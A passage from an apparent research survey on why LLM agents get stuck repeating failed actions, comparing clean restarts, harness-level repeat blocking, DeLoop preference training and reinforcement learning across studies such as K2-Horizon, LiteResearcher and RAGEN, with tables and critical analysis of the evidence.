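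In another case, the researchers took the student's reasoning just before its final loop and let the teacher continue from there. The teacher made progress, so the preceding text alone did not force a loop. A higher temperature stopped most loops but did not correct the learning errors, and the student's responses remained longer than its teacher's. All these loops occurred in written reasoning, with no tool returning an error, so they are indirect evidence about why models repeat failed actions.

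Random errors in an agent's observations can also interrupt a pattern of repeated actions. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) tested a model that chose which joint of a mechanical puzzle to move, and randomly reversed some of the joint states reported to it. Repeated sequences of moves fell to their lowest level, about 26 percent below that with accurate observations, when each state had a 40 percent chance of being reversed. They became more common again at higher error rates. Trials with more repetition had lower success rates, but this correlation (r = −0.69) does not show which caused the other.

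### Should the agent start again from a clean context?

If failed attempts mislead a model, one obvious remedy is to delete them before it tries again. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, recommends this on the basis of a simple model. An attempt consists of T steps, all of which must succeed. Each step fails with probability ε₀ if the input is clean and with a higher probability ε₁ if it contains a failed attempt. The first attempt therefore succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T and each later one with probability p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T. The chance of success within K attempts is

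1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1).

Deleting each failed attempt changes the probability of at least one success in K attempts to 1 − (1 − p₀)^K. Under the model's assumption that p₁ is smaller than p₀, a clean restart must therefore have a higher chance of success.

Yang estimated the harm from old attempts using published results from Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks on the first attempt and 81.2 percent within three. Three independent attempts with the same chance of success would have solved 98.6 percent. The shortfall implies that each retry after a failure had only an 11.3 percent chance of success (p₁ = 0.113). Assuming eight steps per attempt, the error rate per step rises from 3.4 percent on the first attempt to 23.9 percent on retries, a ratio of 7.1.

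The close fit does not test the model, because Yang chose the one unknown, p₁, to match the one remaining result. A simpler explanation, which does not assume that old attempts do harm, fits equally well. If the agent cannot solve 18.8 percent of the tasks and solves each of the others with probability 0.937 per attempt, it will also solve 76.1 percent of all tasks on the first attempt and 81.2 percent within three attempts.

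Results from agents that start afresh on each attempt are another reason for doubt. USEagent solved 33.2 percent of its tasks on the first attempt and 49.5 percent within five. If every attempt had an independent 33.2 percent chance of success, it would have solved 86.7 percent within five. Yang attributes this gap to differences in task difficulty, since no failed attempt remained in the input. Such differences could also explain all of Verdent's smaller gap.

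Gumaan tested the remedy directly and found that it produced the most repetition. Qwen2.5 0.5B worked on 24 office tasks, with six steps per task and greedy decoding, and made its own mistakes. The harnesses differed in how they handled a failed call, and one blocked the model from writing that call again.

| Harness | Tasks solved | Failed calls that were exact repeats | Runs that ended in a loop |
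|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the failed call and error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Adds an instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaces the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Keeps the record but blocks repeats | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Uses the description and blocks repeats | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Deletes the failed step | 33% | 80% | 67% |

In the last row, deleting the failed step gives the model the same input that led to the failure, so under greedy decoding it writes the same call again. In a six-step run where the second step fails, the agent makes five failed calls, and four of them (80 percent) are repeats. The percentages of tasks solved and of runs that ended in a loop add up to 100, which suggests that the agent never recovered from a failure.

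Yang's formula assumes that each clean attempt has an independent chance of success. But if the agent uses greedy decoding and the environment hasn't changed, each clean attempt repeats the first, so the chance of success stays at p₀ however many attempts the agent makes.

Random sampling helps only if the model is likely to choose a different action. Let s be the chance that the model writes the failed action again when the record of it is deleted, and r the chance when the record is kept. Deleting the record reduces immediate repeats only if s is smaller than r. For Gumaan's planted errors, s averaged 0.06 and r 0.54, so deletion would help. For an agent's own errors under greedy decoding, s is 1, so deletion can increase repeats but not reduce them. In Chen and colleagues' test, which used sampling, s was 0.49 and r 0.03, although many of those calls had not failed. Restarting without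 the record is therefore reasonable after an error the model would seldom make again, but a poor choice when the failed action was the one it was most likely to write.

The two papers also measure different outcomes. Yang predicts whether the agent solves the whole task, while Gumaan's clearest result is about repeated calls. Deleting failures lowered the number of solved tasks from ten to eight, too small a difference to establish how deletion affects success. Yang's agent restarts the entire task, while Gumaan's returns to the point just before the failed call and keeps its earlier successful steps. A full restart could help an agent that has built twenty steps of work on a wrong diagnosis, even if a restart at the last step would only reproduce the error, but neither paper tests this.

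The other harnesses reduced repetition without increasing the number of solved tasks, except for the instruction, which increased solved tasks but had no clear effect on repeats. Blocking can also turn a blind repeat into a varied retry. In one task, an agent trying to save a converted distance to a file made the same faulty call five times. When the harness blocked the repeat, the agent added pieces of the error message to the call as an extra argument, and it still failed. Gumaan also counted calls as repeats if they differed only in the order of their arguments, but this looser count misses calls with an added argument.

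On this task, the agent wrote the same call five times even though a description had replaced the call's text in its input. It worked out the same wrong answer each time from the task and the list of tools, so copying cannot explain this loop.

Gumaan recommends that a harness change the input after a failure and leave out the failed call. For larger models, the form of the record may matter less. At another set of looping points, Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B either the original record, a one-line statement of the action and its result, or no record. The model repeated the call in 15.3 percent of samples with the original record, 17.6 percent with the statement, and 43.3 percent with no record.

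## Whether stopping repetition makes agents succeed more often

Agents that repeat themselves fail more often, but the repetition may not cause the failures. A loop can use up the steps an agent needed to finish its task, so preventing the loop should raise the success rate. But an agent can also loop because it doesn't know how to do the task, and then preventing the loop only changes how the agent fails. Several research groups have tested this by reducing repetition and counting how many more tasks their agents solved.

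### Why looping runs fail more often

On the CodeGym coding problems, with context compression, Chen and colleagues found that looping runs failed more often in all six models they compared:

| Model | Failed when the run had a loop | Failed when it had none |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 68% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41% | 13% |
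| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 12% |

Task difficulty alone could produce a gap in failure rates as large as Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Suppose that 120 of 300 tasks are hard, and that the agent fails 60 percent of the hard tasks and none of the easy ones. It loops on 80 hard tasks and 20 easy ones, but looping doesn't affect whether it fails. Then 48 of the 100 runs with loops fail (48 percent) and 24 of the 200 runs without loops fail (12 percent), the same rates as observed.

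Task difficulty can lead to both repetition and failure. All 19 coding agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied took longer on harder tasks, which left more time for loops.

Many agents loop and still succeed. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) studied agents that operate graphical interfaces and found loops in 21 percent of successful runs with detailed instructions and 27 percent with concise ones. In *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), agents called the same failed tool again after about 47 percent of errors, in both successful and failed runs. That figure counts calls to the same tool, so some of these retries may have been adaptive.

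Many failures also involve no loop. *SpaceAct* (2026) tested agents on three-dimensional tasks and found that they were stuck in loops in nearly half of the 227 unsolved episodes and stalled without looping in most of the rest. When the task was to design a mechanism, agents stalled without looping in 12 of the 14 unsolved episodes. Loops were most common, at 60 percent, in tasks that required precise movement, where agents misjudged positions and kept hitting the same obstacle or turning the camera. Stopping those agents from hitting the obstacle again would not have shown them where it was.

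### Interrupting repeated commands

Yang and colleagues tried to stop the long runs of similar commands that were common in their small coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. They changed the harness to add a warning after four consecutive file views or six consecutive uses of any other base command, with advice to try something else, such as searching for the relevant code. If the run reached six file views or eight uses of another base command, the harness discarded each further repeat and sampled a new action from the model, up to ten times, until the base command changed. One step later, it also began inserting messages into the model's side of the conversation or raising the temperature.

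Repetition fell sharply, but the model solved 192 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (38.4 percent), slightly below its usual 40.2 percent. Variations on the method gave similar results. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated actions may be a sign that a task is difficult for the model rather than a separate cause of failure.

The size of the improvement that did not occur supports them. At least a quarter of the model's runs had contained ten or more similar commands in a row, and 89 percent of such runs failed. To reach 40.2 percent overall, the model must have solved about half of its other tasks. If repetition had been the only reason the repetitive runs failed more often, stopping it would have raised their success rate to about half as well, for a total of around 250 solved tasks.

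However, the harness compared only base commands, so it could interrupt useful reading, and it accepted any new command, including one based on the same mistaken belief. The experiment is therefore good evidence that long runs of similar commands were not the main obstacle, but weaker evidence about exact repeats of failed actions.

Chen and colleagues used a program that blocks exact repeats of earlier calls, and it did not help either. Qwen3-8B solved 25.3 percent of the CodeGym tasks with the blocker and 25.1 percent without it. The model still proposed almost as many repeated calls per task (4.8, compared with 5.3 without the blocker), and each one used up a turn.

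Gumaan's agent also didn't solve more tasks when the harness blocked repeats. The model was very small, and about 18 percent of its actions were prose where the harness expected a tool call. Blocking repeats doesn't prevent those errors.

### Imitating successful runs

Training can reduce repetition and teach a model what to do instead. Pan and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder to imitate 491 successful runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows percentages before and after training. Three identical actions in a row count as a loop.

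| Test set and model size | Stuck in a loop | Changed no code | Solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, 7B | 47.0 / 31.0 | 40.3 / 29.7 | 1.0 / 10.0 |
| SWE-bench Lite, 14B | 31.7 / 27.1 | 49.7 / 18.1 | 2.7 / 12.7 |
| SWE-bench Lite, 32B | 16.7 / 18.1 | 27.0 / 18.1 | 3.0 / 15.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 7B | 39.6 / 21.0 | 45.8 / 33.8 | 1.8 / 10.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 14B | 32.1 / 21.3 | 44.9 / 14.5 | 4.0 / 16.4 |
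| SWE-bench Verified, 32B | 29.4 / 23.8 | 9.5 / 13.8 | 7.0 / 20.6 |

Looping fell by 4.6 to 18.6 percentage points in five of the six comparisons, and success rose in all six. But the fall in looping cannot account for most of the gains. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of runs in which the 32B model got stuck fell by 5.6 points, while its success rate rose by 13.6. Even if the model had solved every task on which it no longer got stuck, that would explain less than half of the gain. Success rose by more points than looping fell in four of the six comparisons. On SWE-bench Lite, the 32B model looped slightly more after training but solved five times as many tasks.

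The two largest drops in looping, both in the 7B model, came with the two smallest gains in success. Most of the models also became much more likely to change some code, which an agent must do to solve a task. Training on successful runs probably taught the models several things, such as how to use the editing tool, and looping may have decreased as a result.

### Training a model on its own loops

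Chen and colleagues' method, DeLoop, targets loops more directly. It takes its training examples from the agent's own runs:

1. The agent works on training tasks, and a program marks every looping action (a repeated call with the same result).
2. For each looping action, the program looks for the first later step in the same run that is not a looping action and uses a different call.
3. It pairs the two actions and attaches to both the history the agent had just before the looping action. If the agent never broke the loop, the program makes no pair.

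In the earlier example about counting clusters of servers, the program labels the repeated search as rejected and the agent's later action, marking the server as visited, as preferred. In another pair, the preferred action is to submit a final answer. The program never checks whether a run succeeded, and 82.6 percent of the 8,000 pairs used for Qwen3-8B came from runs that failed.

The pairs then go into direct preference optimisation, a standard way of training a model to prefer one response to another. Let x be the history, y⁺ the preferred action and y⁻ the looping action. With π as the model in training and π_ref as a frozen copy of the original, define

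z = log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)].

Training minimises −log σ(βz), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) and β = 0.05. At the start the two models are the same, so z is zero. As the preferred action gains probability relative to the looping one, z grows and each pair influences the model less.

The formula depends only on this difference, so a model can satisfy it by making the looping action very unlikely without making the preferred action more likely. This happened in training, where the recorded average log-probability of the looping action fell from −40.6 to −132.6 and that of the preferred action also fell slightly, from −44.0 to −51.1.

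The same pattern appeared at 250 new points where Qwen3-8B had looped before DeLoop training. After training, the share of these points at which the model chose the looping action fell from 15.6 to 6.0 percent, while the share at which it submitted a final answer rose from 3.6 to 24.0 percent. It chose the action that had originally broken the loop about as often as before (20.8 percent before training and 19.2 percent after). DeLoop therefore mainly taught the model to stop repeating itself, often by submitting an answer instead, and taught it much less about how to get past the obstacle.

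The preferred action still mattered. When Chen and colleagues trained the model to choose it over the looping action, about 6 percent of runs still looped. When they replaced the preferred action with a random one from the same history, 41.9 percent looped after training. When they trained the model only to imitate the preferred actions, without the looping ones for contrast, 37.7 percent did.

### Fewer loops, and sometimes more success

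Chen and colleagues trained each of five models on pairs from its own runs and tested it on new CodeGym tasks under compression. The table shows the results before and after training.

| Model | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7% / 2.0% | 17.8% / 19.4% | 17.5 / 5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% / 6.1% | 25.1% / 25.9% | 15.0 / 4.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% / 12.9% | 37.7% / 44.8% | 13.5 / 8.8 |
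| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% / 12.3% | 45.1% / 52.3% | 15.3 / 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% / 26.0% | 49.7% / 55.3% | 19.2 / 15.0 |

Looping became less frequent in every model, but only the three that could already solve more than a third of the tasks improved by more than two points. This fits the idea that looping lowers an agent's success only if the agent could otherwise do the task. Compression had lowered the scores of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B by about nine points each, and training restored about seven. Qwen3-8B had lost 6.6 points and regained 0.8.

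If looping caused the entire earlier gap in failure rates, success should have risen by roughly that gap multiplied by the drop in the share of looping runs. Qwen3-8B's looping runs failed 17.2 points more often than its other runs, and their share fell by 51.2 points. This predicts a gain of 0.512 × 17.2, or about 8.8 points, which is eleven times the actual gain. For Qwen3-14B, the same calculation predicts 7.1 points, and the actual gain was 7.2.

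Another experiment weakens the evidence from the close match for Qwen3-14B. Chen and colleagues also trained this model on the 8,000 pairs from Qwen3-8B. Its loop rate fell further, to 9.3 percent, but it solved 44.3 percent of the tasks, slightly fewer than before any training. The reduction in loops therefore does not by itself explain why Qwen3-14B improved in the main experiment.

Other experiments with Qwen3-8B separate looping from success even more clearly:

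| Change to Qwen3-8B | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |
| DeLoop with a higher learning rate | 0.7% | 19.3% | 1.6 |
| Pairs from other environments only | 55.3% | 31.3% | 15.1 |
| Temperature raised to 0.7 | 63.3% | 29.3% | 17.0 |
| Penalty on repeated tokens | 65.7% | 29.0% | 16.9 |

The model with the higher learning rate almost never looped because it gave up after one or two steps. The last three versions looped about as often as the original or more often, but solved more tasks. Most of these rows come from a single run through 300 tasks, so a difference of three or four points could be chance. Judging by all the rows together, a low loop rate is still a poor sign that an agent has improved.

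DeLoop reduces looping by more than shorter runs alone would explain. Looping actions fell from 22.3 to 4.1 percent of steps six through ten. Qwen3-8B also used 47 percent fewer tokens per task. On the 164 tasks where the trained model answered within four steps on average, it and the untrained model were each right in 30.1 percent of runs, though the trained model took 2.7 steps and the untrained model took 13.0. The untrained model's extra steps and loops therefore neither raised nor lowered its accuracy on these tasks.

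Results in other environments are similar. Chen and colleagues trained a second version of Qwen3-8B, adding pairs from household tasks in ALFWorld and from Terminal-Bench. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, the share of runs with loops fell from 73.7 to 40.9 percent, and the success rate fell from 7.0 to 5.8 percent. In ALFWorld, the share with loops fell from 55.2 to 27.6 percent, and the success rate rose by less than a percentage point. On 830 web research questions, the share with loops fell from 22.4 to 1.2 percent, and accuracy stayed the same.

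Qwen3-32B was an exception. After training only on CodeGym pairs, it solved 42.5 percent of the ALFWorld tasks, up from 33.6 percent, although its loop rate there fell only from 64.9 to 54.5 percent. The drop in looping could explain this gain only if the model solved nearly every task on which it stopped looping. Loops may also have become shorter in the runs that still had them, or the training may have helped in some other way.

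### False observations that break a loop

An agent can also leave a loop by accident. The mechanical puzzle in *Probing an Embodied LLM* has four joints, and the position of one joint can lock another. The agent has 20 moves to free a target joint and must work out the dependencies by seeing which joints move. In a physical version with a robot arm, OpenAI's o1 solved 80 percent of trials whether it received camera images or an exact description of the joints. Although it often misread the ordinary colour images, it reached that level after 11 moves with them, compared with 15 with the exact description.

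The researchers suspected that the misreadings were helping, and tested this with GPT-4o in the simulation that reversed some of the reports. GPT-4o solved 23.3 percent of trials with accurate reports and roughly two thirds, about 2.85 times as many, with 40 percent of the reports reversed. It also repeated itself least at that level. Success fell when more reports were reversed.

Plausibly, a failed move doesn't change the joints, so the agent sees the same state again and has no new reason to choose differently. A false report changes the input and may prompt a different move. The paper cautions that the simulation is only evidence for a possible mechanism, and that higher success under noise does not mean better reasoning. The simulation used one older model and one puzzle, with 30 trials at each noise level.

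Fewer loops seem to explain only part of the improvement. About 80 percent of trials contained a loop when reports were accurate. At the best noise level, that share fell by at most 26 points, while success rose by about 43 points. Noise may also have led the agent to try more combinations of joints, which helps in a small puzzle with no penalty for wrong moves. Giving a coding agent false test results would not be an acceptable way to get the same effect.

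### Stopping a repeat and supplying a better action

*Stop Going in Circles* separates the effect of blocking repeated actions from the effect of providing a new plan. Its agent normally uses Jev, a fast model that scores a list of permitted actions without writing reasoning. On MapReader, a text game about navigation and retrieval, Jev solved all 36 tasks in which it did not repeat itself, but only 3 of the 64 in which it did.

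When Jev tried an action a third time in the same state, the program either took Jev's next-best action or briefly handed control to a reasoning model.

| Game | Jev alone | Next-best action | Reasoning model takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.6% | 88.8% | 98.6% |
| MapReader | 39.0% | 62.0% | 99.1% |
| TextWorld cooking | 54.0% | 66.0% | 84.1% |

The last column averages seven reasoning models. Blocking helped in all three games, unlike in the coding experiments. One likely reason is that Jev could fall back on a short list of valid actions, while a coding agent has to write its next command itself.

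Blocking also removed more repetition than the reasoning model did. On MapReader, Jev alone took 5,462 actions beyond the limit of two per state. Switching to the next-best action cut this to 42, and help from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cut it to 282. The agent with DeepSeek's help still solved 35 more tasks than the one that switched to the next-best action, so better planning helped more than removing the remaining repeats.

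Part of that gain comes from using a stronger model, but the timing also mattered. When another reasoning model, GLM-5.3, took over at random moments for about the same number of actions, the agent solved 74 percent of the MapReader tasks, compared with 99 percent when it took over at loops. The comparison is imperfect because the random version returned control after one action instead of two. It still suggests that a loop is a useful sign that an agent needs help, even when the loop itself is not the main problem.

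In the cooking games, blocking repeats cut the number of games that ran out of steps from 43 to 21. Successes rose by 12, but games lost through an irreversible mistake, such as ruining an ingredient, rose from 3 to 13, so nearly half of the games saved from a loop failed in another way. With GPT-6 Astra as the helper, no game ran out of steps, but 17 still ended after an irreversible action by Jev. GPT-6 Astra solved all 100 games when it made every decision itself.

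Stopping repetition helps an agent succeed when it already has a workable alternative and enough steps left to use it. On MapReader, this was true of roughly 23 of Jev's 61 failures, because its second choice was good enough once the program had ruled out the repeated action. In nearly all the others, Jev needed a plan that it did not produce, and the repetition was only a symptom of that. SWE-agent-LM-32B and Qwen3-8B seem to have mostly had the same problem, since they repeated themselves far less after the interventions but solved hardly any more tasks.

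## Whether agentic reinforcement learning reduces loops

DeLoop trained models to avoid their own recorded loops, and the models often did so by simply stopping sooner. Agentic reinforcement learning is less direct because it rewards the model for the outcomes of whole tasks. It could reduce exact repeats. It could also reduce loops of any form, including those in which the agent keeps rewording a hopeless attempt, and it could increase adaptive retries.

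Each of these changes can happen without the others. The best evidence comes from comparing a single model before and after agentic reinforcement learning. A comparison between two models, such as METR's of GPT-4 and o1, mixes the effect of this training with many other differences.

### What a reward for success can teach

Many developers use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or a close relative of it. The model attempts the same task several times. If attempt i earns the reward r_i, training gives it the score

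A_i = (r_i − mean of all the rewards) / (standard deviation of all the rewards).

Training makes everything the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the attempt's score is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose two of eight attempts pass the tests and receive a reward of 1, while the other six receive 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each successful attempt a score of 1.73 and each failed one a score of −0.58.

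Agentic reinforcement learning should discourage exact repeats, because long loops occur mostly in failed attempts. If an agent ran one command thirty times before it failed, much of the correction for that attempt applies to that command.

Making exact repeats less likely doesn't determine what the agent does instead. Suppose that after a failed test run, a model repeats the command 60 percent of the time, runs an equally hopeless reworded version 30 percent of the time, and makes a repair based on a new diagnosis 10 percent of the time. If training eliminates the exact repeats but keeps the three-to-one ratio between the other two options, the model will run the reworded command 75 percent of the time and make the repair 25 percent of the time.

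A reward for success should eventually favour the repair, but only if the model sometimes tries it during training, and the model learns most slowly from changes of plan that it seldom makes. If all the attempts at a task fail, or all succeed, the rewards are equal, every score is zero, and the model learns nothing from that task. When each of G attempts succeeds with probability q, the chance of this is q^G + (1 − q)^G. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) gives the chance with eight attempts as 43 percent when q is 0.1 and 66 percent when q is 0.05. When q is 0.01, it is 92 percent.

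The score also covers the whole attempt, so if an agent reruns a broken command five times before finding the cause and solving the task, training reinforces the reruns along with the repair. If the agent's usual plan works on most training tasks, it learns to carry out that plan more reliably but gets little practice at recognising when to abandon it.

### Exact repeats and interrupt loops in K2-Horizon

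The most detailed before-and-after counts come from *K2-Horizon*. The largest of the six models it describes, with 375 billion parameters, went through five stages in this order:

1. Pre-training on general text and code.
2. Mid-training on more selective data, including records of agents at work.
3. Reinforcement learning, in which five copies of the model trained separately on search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions.
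4. Merging the weights of the five copies into one model.
5. Supervised fine-tuning on trajectories that other models had produced.

The researchers then ran models from several of these stages on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with a harness called Terminus-2, which gives the agent a terminal that stays open between commands. A command can hang, or run for minutes without printing anything, and the agent has to decide whether to wait or intervene. As before, an interrupt loop means at least five turns in a row that each include a command to interrupt, exit or kill a program.

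| | End of mid-training | After reinforcement learning and merging | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with an interrupt loop | 12.9% | 11.6% | under 1% |
| Turns inside loops that exactly repeat the previous turn's commands | 61.8% | 0.3% | not given |
| Share of repeated commands that are waits | under 5% | about half | nearly all |
| Tasks solved | 37.8% | 46.1% | 70.2% |

Reinforcement learning almost eliminated exact repeats inside loops, but loops remained about as common as before. Even with 712 trials per model, the number used to score the released model, a difference of 1.3 percentage points would often arise by chance.

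The model's written reasoning changed in the same way. The researchers measured what share of the two-word sequences in each passage of reasoning had already appeared in the previous passage. At the end of mid-training, this share was 53 percent inside interrupt loops and 19 percent elsewhere. In 57 trials, the model repeated whole passages word for word, up to 76 times in a row. After reinforcement learning, the share inside loops fell to the level outside them. The agent wrote new reasoning and commands on each turn while it remained stuck. This fits the description of varied retries, although counts of words and commands can't show what the agent believed.

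An agent that mistakes a slow build for a frozen one may press Ctrl-C, type "exit", and then try to kill the process by name, all because of that one mistake.

Supervised fine-tuning removed the loops. Their share fell below 1 percent in its first phase and stayed there. The likely reason is that fine-tuning gave the model many examples of waiting, which it had hardly seen before. In the Terminus-2 trajectories used for fine-tuning, the agent waited on 70.1 percent of the turns that followed unchanged output. In the terminal records from the last part of mid-training, it waited on none of the 446 such turns.

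To wait, a model often sends the same empty keystroke or "sleep" command several times. By the final stage, nearly all of the model's repeated commands were waits of this kind. A detector that compared only the text of commands would flag these waits as loops, even though the released model had learned that waiting was the right response.

These results don't show how well reinforcement learning could remove interrupt loops if developers trained for that. The training tasks were unrelated to Terminal-Bench, and none of the attempts used Terminus-2, so the model had no chance to learn in this harness that waiting helps. The unchanged loop rate shows only that training on other tasks did not reduce these loops. The drop in exact repeats, however, did carry over to the unfamiliar terminal.

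The order of the stages also doesn't show that fine-tuning alone would have been enough, because the model had already been through reinforcement learning. Two smaller models in the family, with 32 and 36 billion parameters, were fine-tuned directly after mid-training, without reinforcement learning. Counting their interrupt loops would be a useful test, but the published counts cover only the largest model.

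The cause of the fall in exact repeats is also uncertain, because the reward did not depend only on outcomes. For the search, knowledge-work and tool-use copies, the researchers subtracted between 0.05 and 0.3 from the reward for attempts that contained malformed, invented or repeated tool calls. For search and tool use, this penalty applied only to attempts that otherwise succeeded, so it counteracted the tendency of a success to reinforce the useless steps that came before it.

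Such penalties can change behaviour quickly. In the knowledge-work copy, the share of attempts with a malformed or invented call fell from 32.2 to 0.1 percent, with almost all of the drop in the first 30 training steps. Its average reward rose by 11.0 points before penalties were subtracted and by 21.3 points after, so about half of the apparent improvement came from avoiding penalties. The penalty on repeated calls may have been just as effective.

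*K2-Horizon* reduced exact repeats by training with a mixture of rewards and penalties. Estimating how much a reward for success would reduce them without the penalty requires evidence from other training runs.

### Fewer wasted searches in LiteResearcher

In *LiteResearcher*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching the web and reading pages, with no penalty for repetition. The agent first imitated 68,231 runs by a stronger search agent. The researchers had kept only runs with correct answers and had removed any with more than three identical calls or more than two tool errors.

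The model still looped after this imitation training. Repeating a search or revisiting a page was a dominant type of failure among the questions it got wrong. Removing long loops from the examples was evidently not enough to prevent looping, and the filter on errors may even have made it worse by leaving the model with few examples of what to do when searches fail.

Reinforcement learning then gave the model 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Over 420 training steps, several measures changed together:

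| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Average length of a run, in tokens | 18,000 | 12,000 |
| Average number of turns | 30 | 24 |
| Share of runs cut off by the length limit | 28% | 2% |

Qu and colleagues infer from these averages that runs became shorter because loops disappeared. This is plausible, but they did not count repeated searches. A run that reaches the length limit without an answer gets no reward, so training favours agents that finish sooner, whether or not they were looping. The researchers also raised the length limit from 32,000 to 48,000 tokens partway through training, which by itself would let more runs finish.

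Other details support their explanation. The agent answered many more questions correctly, which it would not have done if it had only learned to give up earlier. Tool calls fell sharply in the first stage of training, while the limit was constant. In the second stage, the agent made more calls again and its accuracy kept rising, so it had not simply become reluctant to search.

The choice of questions made it easier for the reward to work. Before each stage, the model tried every question eight times, and the researchers kept only those it answered correctly between one and seven times. The model could therefore already succeed on each of these questions, and training had to make the successful kind of search more common. The model got no practice on questions where all eight attempts had failed.

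In one run, the trained agent clearly changed its approach. It had to name an author from six clues, including parents who belonged to the National Rifle Association, three children, and a recurring nightmare about a wolf. For more than a hundred steps, it searched for combinations of the common clues and ruled out over twenty people. It then reasoned that such an odd nightmare must come from an interview, searched for that detail alone, and found the author Melissa Marr. This hand-picked success shows that the trained agent can retry adaptively, but we can't tell whether training taught it to do so without testing the untrained model on the same question.

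### Loops that survive training

Agents can still loop after reinforcement learning on the type of task they face. In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained models on 3,255 automatically generated terminal tasks, with a reward of 1 if the final tests passed and 0 otherwise. Their best model, a version of Qwen3-8B, improved from 1.1 to 6.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

This model failed all five attempts at 77 of the 89 tasks. It got stuck repeating the same sequence of commands on 30 of those 77 tasks (39 percent) and ran out of turns on 20, with both problems occurring on 11. Loops therefore remained after reinforcement learning, but the researchers don't give a loop rate from before training, so we can't tell whether training made them rarer.

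The test made loops more likely to appear because it allowed up to 64 turns, while training attempts had at most 16. The model had never practised beyond turn 16, so the reward had never discouraged loops that began later.

Gandhi and colleagues also measured command diversity, the number of different commands after the first error divided by the total number of commands after it. It averaged 0.49 in successful runs and 0.18 in failed runs with loops. Agents repeated commands even in successful runs, issuing each one about twice on average, compared with between five and six times in failed runs with loops.

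The researchers conclude from this gap that exploring alternatives after an error is crucial. But part of the gap comes from how they chose the runs. They compared successes with failures they had already identified as loops, and a loop has low diversity almost by definition. A ratio of this kind also tends to fall as a run gets longer, because an agent has a limited number of useful commands.

Command diversity is also a poor measure of adaptive retrying because it can be higher for hopeless attempts than for ordinary debugging. Suppose an agent makes ten different edits and runs the same test command after each one. Of its 20 commands, 11 are distinct, so its diversity is 0.55. An agent that tries to launch a server in 20 slightly different ways, all with a program that the system has blocked, has the maximum diversity of 1.

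The evidence on whether reinforcement learning reduces loops of any form is therefore mixed. It probably reduced them in LiteResearcher, where the model was trained on the same kind of search task. In K2-Horizon, it barely changed the interrupt loops in an unfamiliar terminal. These results don't support the idea that an agent trained this way stops looping in general.

### When training itself produces repetition

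Reinforcement learning can also make a model more repetitive. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with half a billion parameters on three small games: a choice between uncertain payoffs, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and FrozenLake, where the player crosses an icy grid. They also trained a model with 3 billion parameters on WebShop, the simulated online shop.

In the payoff game, the model's reasoning was varied at first but later in training became almost the same every time, whatever the game presented. Wang and colleagues call this the "Echo Trap". The model learns from its own attempts, so reasoning that earns a reward becomes more common in the next attempts, which the model then trains on. Alternatives that the model no longer tries can't earn rewards. Performance in the payoff game and Sokoban improved early and then collapsed, but it did not collapse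 in WebShop, where the model already did fairly well before training.

In one FrozenLake run, the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task dropped sharply at step 40, well before the average reward collapsed at step 90. The researchers therefore tried training only on the tasks where rewards varied most. The FrozenLake run remained stable until step 140 instead of step 100 when they kept the top 75 percent of tasks, and did not collapse when they kept the top 50 percent.

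The repetition in these games differs from a loop in a terminal because the model reused its reasoning from one game to the next, which it could do without repeating a failed action within a game. Games also lasted at most five turns, which left little room for a long loop. Still, an agent that has learned only one line of reasoning has fewer alternatives to try when that reasoning fails.

An agent's range of choices can narrow without causing more looping. The spread of probabilities in the LiteResearcher agent's choices shrank steadily within each stage of training, even as its runs became more productive. In Schmied and colleagues' button games, reinforcement learning reduced the models' tendency to pick the most frequent choice.

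*K2-Horizon* reports a related problem in its smaller models, with 3.7 and 7 billion parameters, which tended to produce endless repetitive text. One such response could stall a whole run. The paper attributes the problem to extensive training on long tasks. The researchers added a short final stage in which the models learned from pairs drawn from their own looping outputs, an approach similar to DeLoop's. This removed almost all of the repetitive text. Scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same, while scores on agent tasks such as Terminal-Bench 2.1 improved the most. Both models had been through reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning before this stage, so the loops can't be attributed to either one alone.

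### Adapting to a changed environment

An agent that repeats itself less may not be better at changing its plan. Singh and colleagues tested the ability to change plans more directly by training Qwen3-8B and running it on their pairs of terminal tasks, each made up of an original and a secretly changed version.

They compared three training sets of equal size. The first contained 8,000 ordinary tasks, the second contained 4,000 ordinary tasks and changed versions of 4,000 others, and the third contained 4,000 tasks in both their original and changed versions. None of the test tasks appeared in training. Most runs used GRPO, but one used ECHO, which also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print. The last column of the table divides success on changed tasks by success on the original ones.

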